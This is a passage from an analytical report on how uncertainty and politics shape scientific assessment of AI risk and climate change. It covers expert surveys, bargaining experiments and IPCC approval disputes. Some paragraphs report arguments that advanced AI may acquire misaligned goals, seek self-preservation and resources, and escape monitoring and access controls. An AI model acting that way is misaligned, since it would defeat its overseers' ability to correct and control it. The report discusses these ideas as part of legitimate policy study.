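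Neither result establishes cause and effect. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may read about it and then look for jobs in it. A sceptic who finds the basic argument weak has little reason to learn its vocabulary. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to an ordinary news article. Opinions changed too little to show a definite effect. That counts slightly against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the case, although five minutes of reading is not comparable to years in the field. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people before and after they change jobs.

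There is less evidence on how experts' views differ between countries. AAAI drew 53% of its respondents from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe, a breakdown that does not separate China from the rest of Asia. Field grouped his respondents by job. Neither a Western nor a Chinese delegation can learn from these figures whether the other side's researchers share its own experts' fears. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist on the UN Panel, complained at the session with Bengio that accounts of AI's effects on society "are coming to us from the west".

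### Where two camps part

Field thought his respondents fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The best-developed positions fit these labels less neatly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI transforms society. They want many defences against AI risks, with alignment (training AI to act on human values and intentions) as just one of them. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

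Those who expect people to lose control of AI start from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what we want. A chapter of the AAAI report led by Russell and Vincent Conitzer argues that powerful systems will very probably end up with objectives that differ from ours, and that almost any objective gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes people losing control, predicted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that within two to ten years AI would begin to improve itself in a loop, ending in systems far more capable than people.

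In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the two camps. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with three members of the AI Futures Project and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two sides together. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also backed independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. A delegation could support all of this without deciding which camp is right.

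The sharpest factual dispute between Kapoor and Narayanan and the AI Futures Project is over whether a company could build an AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything without giving it long experience of the outside world. Kapoor and Narayanan think it could not. They argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, and they expect similar limits wherever mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the long delay to the amount of data current systems need, and sees no reason to assume that future systems will need as much.

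Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with the AI Futures Project about who determines how fast AI spreads. They point to cautious institutions such as hospitals, which have been slow to adopt complex prediction tools. The AI Futures Project points to doctors who consult ChatGPT without waiting for the hospital, and above all to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. The two sides also disagree about whether restraints such as monitoring and limited access would control a system much more capable than its supervisors. Kapoor and Narayanan have considerable confidence in these restraints, while the AI Futures Project expects them to fail if alignment has failed.

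Self-improvement is a partial test, since Kapoor and Narayanan have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. They and Bommasani now run trials of open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the first papers that AI agents produced. They see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks with easily checked answers. AI has since proved major open results in mathematics, which is more than either camp foresaw. Their joint essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But a proof is easier to check than most research, so Kapoor and colleagues can accept those results and keep their distinction.

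Governments may wait a long time for events to settle the argument. Several of the essay's authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and found none. Forecasts have also changed over time. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the three of its authors who later co-wrote the essay gave median dates for human-level AI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November their dates had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In 2026 the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

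No established process turns such opinions into a collective scientific position. Bommasani (2025), writing before the UN Panel existed, proposed in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS take on this task, with open debate and a record of remaining disagreements. He distinguished the task from summarising evidence, which the International AI Safety Report already did.

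### What voters might accept

A delegation also has to defend any agreement at home, where the public may see AI quite differently from experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The public also expected slower progress, predicting that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than experts predicted. Experts who warn of rapid change may therefore face a public that dislikes AI but doubts that change will come so soon.

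The institute compared experts with the public as a whole, which leaves open whether concern divides along party lines. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued that the American left had refused to engage seriously with AI and had ceded the debate to the right. That argument concerns a political movement and its writers, and the voters of either party may feel differently. Whether concern is partisan matters most for binding agreements, because a US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, which in practice usually means votes from both parties. Concern shared by both parties would not guarantee those votes, since a voter can fear AI and still distrust an international body that proposes to govern it.

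## Experiments on uncertainty, bargaining and biased reading of evidence

Surveys show how far experts and voters disagree about AI, but not how uncertainty affects a negotiation. Experiments can test this effect on a small scale, because the researcher controls what each group of players knows and keeps the rest of the game the same.

### A game with an unknown threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. Each student received €11, enough to buy 20 poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. The students also had €20 they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up in debt. The instructions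 did not mention climate change.

Each student first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges, none of which were binding. The students then chose their actual contributions simultaneously. In some groups, a computerised wheel then picked the loss, the threshold or both, with every value in a stated range equally likely.

| What the players knew | Average number of chips given | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
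|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Groups facing an unknown threshold proposed more than the others but gave about half as much. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged. With a known threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Two of these groups failed, each because a single member gave far less than pledged.

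One player's incentives explain the difference. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and the other nine players give 15 chips each. The tenth player can then reach the threshold by giving 15 chips, which cost €6 and return €0.75 to that player, for a net cost of €5.25. Keeping the chips would lead to the €15 loss, so it makes sense to give them. This is true even when the size of the loss is uncertain, because the smallest possible loss, €10, is greater than €5.25.

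Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the group has agreed to give 200 to be safe. One expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to the player who gives it, and it costs that player €1. It is worth €2 to the group, so the players do best together if everyone gives all 20 chips, but each does better individually by keeping the last one. The same is true of every other expensive chip, and if all the players keep theirs, the total falls to 100 and disaster is certain.

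Economists call the first situation a coordination game, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others will. They call the second a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by holding back whatever the others do. In the theory behind the experiment, set out in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a treaty to avoid a known threshold needs no extra penalties because the threat of loss is enough to keep countries to it.

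Hai expects uncertainty to help large polluters cooperate. The result does not refute this, because those polluters cooperate to keep their costs down, while the students had to pay more to succeed.

Each chip is worth more when there is less uncertainty, because the chip then has a larger effect on the chance of disaster. With a €15 loss, a chip is worth €0.05 plus €15 divided by the width of the range, which exceeds its €1 price only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction using ranges above and below this width.

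| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Players who gave at least their pledge | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | Four were safe; the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | None had any chance of avoiding the loss |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | None had any chance |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | One had a 7% chance |

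Better science could therefore greatly reduce uncertainty without changing the outcome. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty, yet all ten groups with a 20-chip range still failed. The results for the widest range and for a known threshold exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups. If so, the later work extends the first experiment but doesn't replicate it.

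Players in these games at least knew the odds. In another threshold experiment, cooperation suffered most when players did not know even the odds, although groups coped better if members signalled early that they would contribute a fair share. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

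### Thresholds and losses in AI

Some disputed questions about AI concern where a threshold lies. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its supervisors lose control of it, how much help from a model would enable a novice to make a biological weapon, or at what point AI research by AI systems would begin to accelerate itself. Tests are also unreliable, so governments cannot be sure how close today's systems are to any of these thresholds.

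Other questions are more like the unknown loss. They include how many jobs AI will eliminate, how much damage criminals will do with it, and how many people an engineered disease would kill. If the experiment is a guide, uncertainty about these questions should harm cooperation less.

That conclusion depends on the loss in the game never falling below €10 and on all the players knowing its average. Governments have no agreed average for the loss from AI. A government that considers loss of control impossible expects to lose nothing, so it has no reason to pay for prevention even if everyone agrees where the threshold would be.

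In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a group that expects a larger loss can also tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from 15.8 chips to about 105, and cooperation could survive even if the threshold lay anywhere from 100 to 200. They did not test a loss that large, but the prediction suggests that two governments that both feared human extinction might cooperate without knowing where the danger began. Cheaper prevention would also help. With the loss still at €15, halving the price of the expensive chips would move the line from 15.8 to about 33.

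Barrett and Dannenberg recommended treaties that change the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made joining worthwhile as long as others joined too. An AI treaty would need to offer members something that outsiders wanted and could not easily get elsewhere.

Barrett and Dannenberg's game is a poor model of AI in other respects. Its players were equals who could lose only a few euros, whereas ministers risk jobs, money and military advantage. Players' contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little, but restraint by most AI developers may achieve little if a single developer crosses the threshold. The players also gained nothing from being ahead of one another, while AI companies and governments may gain a lot.

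In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an idealised AI race with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

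Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rival's behaviour mattered more. In the baseline case of the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence that falling behind encouraged risk-taking is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another. Fernández Domingos and Han planned neither analysis in advance.

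If the finding about rivals holds up, a government may be more willing to slow down after seeing its rival do so than after reading another warning about the size of the risk. However, the setback in this game hit only the player who had taken the risk. If a country lost control of an AI system, its more cautious rival could be harmed too. That might make the cautious country less willing to tolerate the other's risk-taking, or make its own caution seem pointless.

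### Politicians and unwelcome numbers

The students all accepted the numbers on their screens, but people with political commitments often find reasons to accept evidence that suits them and reject evidence that does not, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* cites several teams that have found it in elected politicians, including Baekgaard and colleagues (2019).

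A Danish experiment tested this with figures that had only one correct reading. In November 2014 the researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part. Some saw how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. The figures worked out at 84% and 75%, and the councillors had to say which school performed better. Some saw the schools labelled only A and B, while others were told that one was public and the other private, a sensitive distinction in Danish politics. Another group did the same exercise for road maintenance.

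Without the political labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on public services made no significant difference. With the labels, an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose views best fitted the result answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views were most at odds with it. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

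The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias. They gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on patients recovering from injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. Councillors who liked the result became better at reading the figures, while those who disliked it hardly changed. The increase was statistically significant only with five sets, and only when the private provider was better. The experiment gives fairly strong evidence that extra figures did not reduce the bias, and weaker evidence that they increased it.

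Politicians were no more biased than the 1,006 ordinary Danes who took the same tests. But *Biased by Design* reported that politicians resisted efforts to reduce their bias more than the public did, and were more likely to double down on beliefs that conflicted with the evidence.

A city councillor filling in a questionnaire has less at stake than a minister deciding on a treaty, and no staff to check the sums. Delegates at an international meeting also follow instructions, so they may have to dispute a finding they understand perfectly. If biased reading affects AI talks, it probably does most damage earlier, when officials at home decide what the evidence means and write those instructions. These officials have more room for interpretation than the school figures allowed, since much of the evidence on AI has no single correct reading. Sending every government a longer report may therefore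 do little to help them agree.

### Warnings and corrections

Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, studied the effects of telling the public that a field of science is politicised. They used "politicisation" in a narrower sense, to mean stressing scientific uncertainty to cast doubt on a consensus. Their 2,484 American respondents read about either fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas) or carbon nanotubes (tiny tubes that can help turn sunlight into electricity).

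One group gave an opinion on a technology without reading anything first. A second read about a scientific finding in its favour. A third read the same finding, followed by a message that advocates use evidence selectively and that many people are unsure what to believe. Other groups also read a statement that scientists agreed on the technology's benefits and that nobody should politicise the question. Some saw this statement before the message, as a warning, and others saw it afterwards, as a correction.

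| What respondents read | Supported fracking | Supported nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
| Finding and doubtful message | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then finding and doubtful message | 95% | 95% |
| Finding and doubtful message, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, with advance notice that they would have to justify their opinion | 85% | 76% |

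The message casting doubt cancelled the effect of the finding, but warning respondents in advance prevented this. A correction afterwards did much less unless respondents knew they would have to give reasons. This suggests that asking delegations to explain publicly why they reject a finding might help, though the evidence on politicians' resistance makes it doubtful that officials would respond as the public did.

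These effects are unusually large, partly because most respondents knew little about either technology. Bolsen and Druckman acknowledged that the effects might be close to the maximum possible. The warning also went beyond defending the original finding by claiming that a consensus of scientists preferred the technology on environmental grounds. The researchers later told respondents that this claim was debatable. People may therefore believe a warning whether or not the consensus exists, so it can help someone overstate the science as much as protect it.

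In a preregistered experiment, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found that advance warnings put people off unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation itself (*Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*).

For AI, the main difficulty is deciding which scientific claims to defend. A summit chair could fairly warn delegates against attempts to cast doubt on a result that nearly all specialists accept. But specialists disagree about the chance of losing control of AI, and a delegate who says so is describing the evidence accurately.

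### Messages about AI, parties and rival countries

Political messages about AI can change what people want from government without making them more active. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and showed some of them invented political statements about automation and AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements also reduced polarisation. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did.

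Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, likewise found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. Neither experiment was about catastrophe. At the Harvard event on extinction risk, 60% of newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all lowered their estimates. The event had no comparison group of people who didn't attend, so these changes are weak evidence of what the arguments would do elsewhere.

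The statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment did not come from real politicians, and party labels might have changed the result. *How new issues become polarized* found that US legislators from both parties supported early AI policy, partly because the parties had not yet given their members a position to follow. Pew Research Center found that similar shares of Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They differ more over competition with other countries. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to lead in AI. An American president who presented an AI treaty as a concession to China might therefore divide voters who share the same concern about AI.

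Experiments that mention a rival country give mixed results. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested several messages about the dangers of an arms race with China on Americans, and most of the messages had little effect. It concluded that such messages need to explain the trade-offs between policies. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment on an internet forum, asked some readers to imagine a US-China crisis over AI. Those who read the scenario put the chance of an agreement against using AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% for those who did not. However, 38% of those who read the scenario also authorised a military strike in it.

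Public attitudes may also be least favourable to an international agreement in the countries where it would matter most. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, the public preferred international rules to national ones in every country except the United States and China. People who saw AI mainly as a risk had a stronger preference for rules that put safety first, but they differed less from others on whether rules should be national or international.

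## Records of governments negotiating climate science

The people in those experiments were students, councillors and members of the public. The best evidence of how governments themselves treat scientific findings comes from the IPCC's approval sessions. Reporters from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service run by a non-profit institute, attend these sessions and record which countries object to what. No such record exists for AI, because neither of the two AI assessments goes through line-by-line approval.

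### From first draft to approved summary

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors summarise published studies in three main reports, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt, and mitigation, which means limiting emissions. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
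2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau picks the teams, aiming for a spread of scientific views and regions.
3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
4. Governments and experts both review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
5. The authors revise again, and governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
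6. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects.
7. The governments accept the full report without going through it line by line.

Governments vouch for each sentence of the summary, but when they accept the chapters, they say only that these give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The cover must carry the words "not approved in detail".

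Authors attend the line-by-line session to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, and according to Live Science they can veto any text they consider inaccurate. They may also edit a chapter afterwards to match the approved summary, as long as they list the edits. One edit listed in the IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2022) renamed a category of emissions in a footnote and changed a date. Such edits are harmless, but the rule gives critics a reason to check the lists.

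Delegates care about the summary because few people read the rest of the report. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage, and reports by governments and campaigners. Hai points out that the Glasgow Climate Pact, which governments agreed in 2021, also paraphrases several statements from an IPCC summary. A delegate who changes a sentence at the IPCC may be changing text that other diplomats from the same country will later have to argue over.

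### How a phrase on fossil fuels disappeared

The draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report mentioned "the phase-out of fossil fuels". In written comments quoted by Hai, India and Saudi Arabia asked the authors to remove the phrase. China wanted to replace it with a "phase down" of coal power without carbon capture and a phase-out of "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies. China's wording was almost identical to what governments had agreed in Glasgow a few months earlier, so it would have put a diplomatic compromise into a summary of research.

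The approval session was the longest the IPCC had ever held, according to The New Republic. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* reported that European governments failed to prevent weaker language on phasing out coal, oil and gas. Saudi Arabia also won repeated references to carbon capture and storage. The summary ended up 22 pages longer than a mid-March draft and used the term "phase-out" once, about "emissions-intensive facilities".

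In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, a major oil producer, presided over the UN climate summit, COP28. The summit's president said there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels in order to keep warming below 1.5 °C. A spokesperson later said he had been "quoting the science". Hai argues that the Emirates could say this partly because governments had already removed the phrase about phasing out fossil fuels from the IPCC's summary.

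The approved summary still reported that in scenarios which hold warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world typically uses about 95% less coal, 60% less oil and 45% less gas in 2050 than in 2019. The president had a case if "phase-out" meant that all three must reach zero by 2050, but not if he meant that scientists had no findings on how fast fossil fuel use would need to fall.

India and Saudi Arabia could also defend their request, because IPCC rules require a summary to be "policy-neutral", and a sentence about what governments need to phase out is closer to advice than one about what happens in a set of scenarios. In 2023, governments met to approve the summary of a report that combined the findings of the whole assessment cycle. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland proposed saying that fossil fuels were the root cause of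 climate change, and that the line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected. Policy neutrality is a weaker defence of that objection, because the line described a cause and did not recommend a policy.

Anecdotes like these come from people looking for deleted sentences. They cannot show how often governments try to weaken a finding, or which governments usually oppose each other.

### Counting the objections

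Hai tried to answer both questions by turning the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports into data. In 2014, for example, India and Saudi Arabia proposed changing a sentence in the mitigation summary, and New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland opposed the change. Hai recorded India and Saudi Arabia as opposing the draft wording and the other four as supporting it. He did this for 574 statements in six summaries, three approved in 2013 and 2014 and three in 2021 and 2022. He then dropped countries that had taken part fewer than twice, which left 86 countries and 3,655 possible pairs.

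He then estimated each country's "ideal point", its position on a line, by adapting a method political scientists use to place legislators from left to right. Without any information about what the votes were on, a statistical model places legislators who nearly always vote together close to each other, and one who nearly always votes against them far away. In Hai's version, a country that tries to change a draft sentence is probably far from it, and a country that defends the sentence is probably close. The model treats silence as a position in between. Hai fixed the scale by setting Germany at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1.

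The United States and other countries that industrialised early are at the same end as Germany, emerging economies such as India are at the other end with Saudi Arabia, and small countries mostly fall in the middle. If the main quarrel were between polluters and victims, China, India and the United States would be together at one end, with small island states at the other.

Hai compared these positions with each country's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2013 and its ideal point in UN General Assembly votes, which political scientists use to measure support for a US-led international order. UN voting alone explained about 42% of the variation in IPCC positions, emissions alone explained less than 5%, and the two together explained about half. UN voting explained 48% of the variation that emissions left unexplained, and emissions explained 13% of the variation that UN voting left unexplained.

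A country's UN votes on unrelated matters are a better guide to its behaviour in discussions of climate science than how much it pollutes. Hai interprets this pattern as conflict among large polluters over the distribution of climate costs, but it could also come from general rivalry between governments. UN votes reflect a country's colonial history, wealth and alliances as well as its view of climate costs, and its delegates may simply oppose the same governments at the IPCC that they oppose everywhere else. The result holds when Hai controls for national income, but this does not separate the two explanations.

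### A small effect of uncertainty

Hai's theory also predicts that rival polluters will quarrel less when the science is unsettled. To test this, Hai scored every pair of countries on every statement. A pair got 100 if the two took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if they did not engage with each other. Nearly all the scores are 0, and the average is 0.07. He then rated each statement from 1 (very high confidence) to 4 (low or very low confidence), using the confidence labels that IPCC authors attach to their findings.

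Countries further apart in UN voting agreed less, as expected. In the fullest analysis, each standard deviation of distance lowered two countries' agreement score by about 0.24 on the most certain statements and about 0.15 on the least certain. Opposed countries therefore clashed less over uncertain science. The article's text at one point describes the relevant coefficient as negative, but its table lists it as positive (0.03), which matches this finding.

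The effect is tiny in practice. The United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 of the 574 statements and opposite sides on 22. For two countries at opposite extremes, moving from the most certain science to the least would raise the score by about 0.37, though this estimate is imprecise. That is equivalent to the United States and Saudi Arabia disagreeing on two fewer statements across both rounds of reports. Hai considers this substantial because it is about as large as the predicted gap between the United States' score with Saudi Arabia and its score with Japan. The comparison may equally show that scores differ little between pairs when most countries say nothing about most sentences.

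Hai found no sign that polluters and low-emitting countries clashed more over uncertain statements, which was the other half of the prediction. He describes the evidence for his hypotheses as mixed.

Several features of the data limit what anyone can conclude from them:

- *The science was already mature.* In 1990 the IPCC treated it as uncertain whether human activity was warming the planet, and by 2021 it called the human influence "unequivocal". Hai's records start in 2013, so they compare very certain findings with somewhat less certain ones. AI risk is closer to where climate science stood in 1990, and applying his estimate to it means going well outside the range he observed.

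- *Small delegations rarely speak.* A Pacific island with two delegates may care intensely about a sentence and still say nothing, in which case the model gives it a moderate position. Vulnerable countries are often the ones with few staff, so Hai may be underestimating the conflict between them and the polluters. The Bulletin also sometimes reports that named countries "and others" objected, and Hai could count only the countries it named.

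- *The results are correlations.* Nobody assigned confidence labels to findings at random. Low-confidence statements may concern subjects on which less money depends, which would make for calmer discussions whatever the uncertainty. Hai compares statements within the same section of a report, and this deals with only part of the problem.

### Fossil fuel income and missing information

Emissions may also be the wrong measure of what a government has at stake. Hai cites Bayer and Crippa (2024), who found that domestic economic interests, especially income from fossil fuels, drive governments' participation in the IPCC, both in written comments and in approval sessions. Saudi Arabia emits far less than China or India, but its economy depends on oil exports. Hai's 13% would leave out most of that interest, so his result does not show that material interests hardly matter. However, Bayer and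 Crippa's finding is about participation, and a government with a lot to lose might participate without distorting anything.

A government can also influence an assessment by withholding information. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Global Governance Under Populism*, argued that populist governments endanger international organisations by withholding information these bodies rely on. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin would not show this, since its reporters can record objections to a sentence but not the withheld data that would have changed it.

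The IPCC has some protection against the withholding of evidence because it works mainly from published research, most of which is open to any government and hard to withdraw. A body that depends on unpublished data from governments or companies has much less protection. Withholding would also be harder to prove than objecting, because a country with poor records and a country with something to hide both submit nothing.

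### The deadlock over the next reports

Since 2024, governments have been unable to agree on when the IPCC should publish its seventh round of reports. The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, which is due to end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. The stocktake is meant to guide the next national targets, and the following one comes five years later.

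Basu (2026) reported in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three main reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

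This line-up only partly fits Hai's pattern. China and India are on the opposite side from most rich countries, as he would expect. But the poorest states have sided with the rich ones, and Kenya, which is not a large polluter, has sided with Saudi Arabia.

At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments reduced the possible timetables to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, listed:

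| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even the quickest options would deliver only the physical science report by then, with the other two arriving in time for the political part at the end of the year. That weakens the case for hurrying but doesn't remove it, because ministers at COP33 could still use the reports. Bomzan also notes, in an account published by the Third World Network, that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years.

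The talks in Addis Ababa were the sixth in a row to end without a decision, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying science that people needed "to help us save lives". Those who want the slower timetable also appeal to science. Bomzan says they want to avoid "politicising" climate science by tying it to the stocktake. Neither side is disputing a scientific finding here, so the label "politicising" is not evidence of which side is right.

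In the previous IPCC cycle, governments took just under two years to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* from April. This time they have taken almost three and a half years and still have not agreed. Carbon Brief reported that Antigua and Barbuda complained in late 2025 that such timetables are normally procedural and "not negotiated by governments". Under the IPCC's written rules, governments decide the schedule and budget, though Antigua and Barbuda may have described the custom correctly.

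Some countries then objected to budgets that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. Governments met online in early December and approved part of a budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed talks. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to attend, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten had managed to attend. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the work on physical science, calling the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading".

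Governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that the IPCC could publish all the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have already got it without having to persuade anybody. The IPCC works by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects, and failing to agree before a deadline has the same effect as deciding to wait.

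In February 2025 the American government reportedly refused to let its officials attend an IPCC session in Hangzhou, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered government agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other organisations and treaties as soon as possible, in a memorandum published as the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum gave no reasons specific to the IPCC and said only that membership of the listed bodies was contrary to American interests.

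In practice, withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part and stops paying. Under IPCC rules, any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is a member, so a later administration could probably return without much difficulty. Until then, American delegates cannot object to a sentence in the IPCC's summaries, and their government will not have approved the summaries that other countries quote to it.

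### What approval protects and what it loses

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that a government cannot easily disown what it has approved. The IPCC (2024) says that endorsement underpins a report's authority, and that discussing each line makes the summary clearer and more direct. The best example is from the 2021 session, where every government, including those of oil exporters, agreed to say that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet. None of them could then plausibly treat the cause of warming as an open question at a climate summit. A report by independent scientists could have said the same thing without putting any government in that position.

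Governments also cut less from IPCC summaries during approval than is commonly thought. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts and found that summaries usually grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval, but shrank in politically sensitive cases where governments failed to agree. In one summary tracked from start to finish, the authors made most of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments, and these changes mainly improved clarity and rigour.

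How much a summary grew is a poor measure of whether a finding survived, though, because additions can weaken the emphasis even when nothing is cut. The 2022 mitigation summary grew by 22 pages, and some of the additions were the references to carbon capture that Saudi Arabia wanted.

Critics say this happens regularly. In Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, Lili Fuhr of the Center for International Environmental Law, which is allowed to observe the talks, said governments bring legitimate concerns to the approval sessions but also vested interests, especially when they own fossil fuel companies whose representatives join their delegations to climate meetings.

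The authors' veto does little to prevent this, because it applies to inaccurate statements, not omissions. Dropping Finland's sentence about the root cause of climate change made nothing else in the summary false, so the authors had nothing to veto. The same was true of dropping the phase-out language, and at COP28 its absence helped a government that wanted to deny that a phase-out had scientific support.

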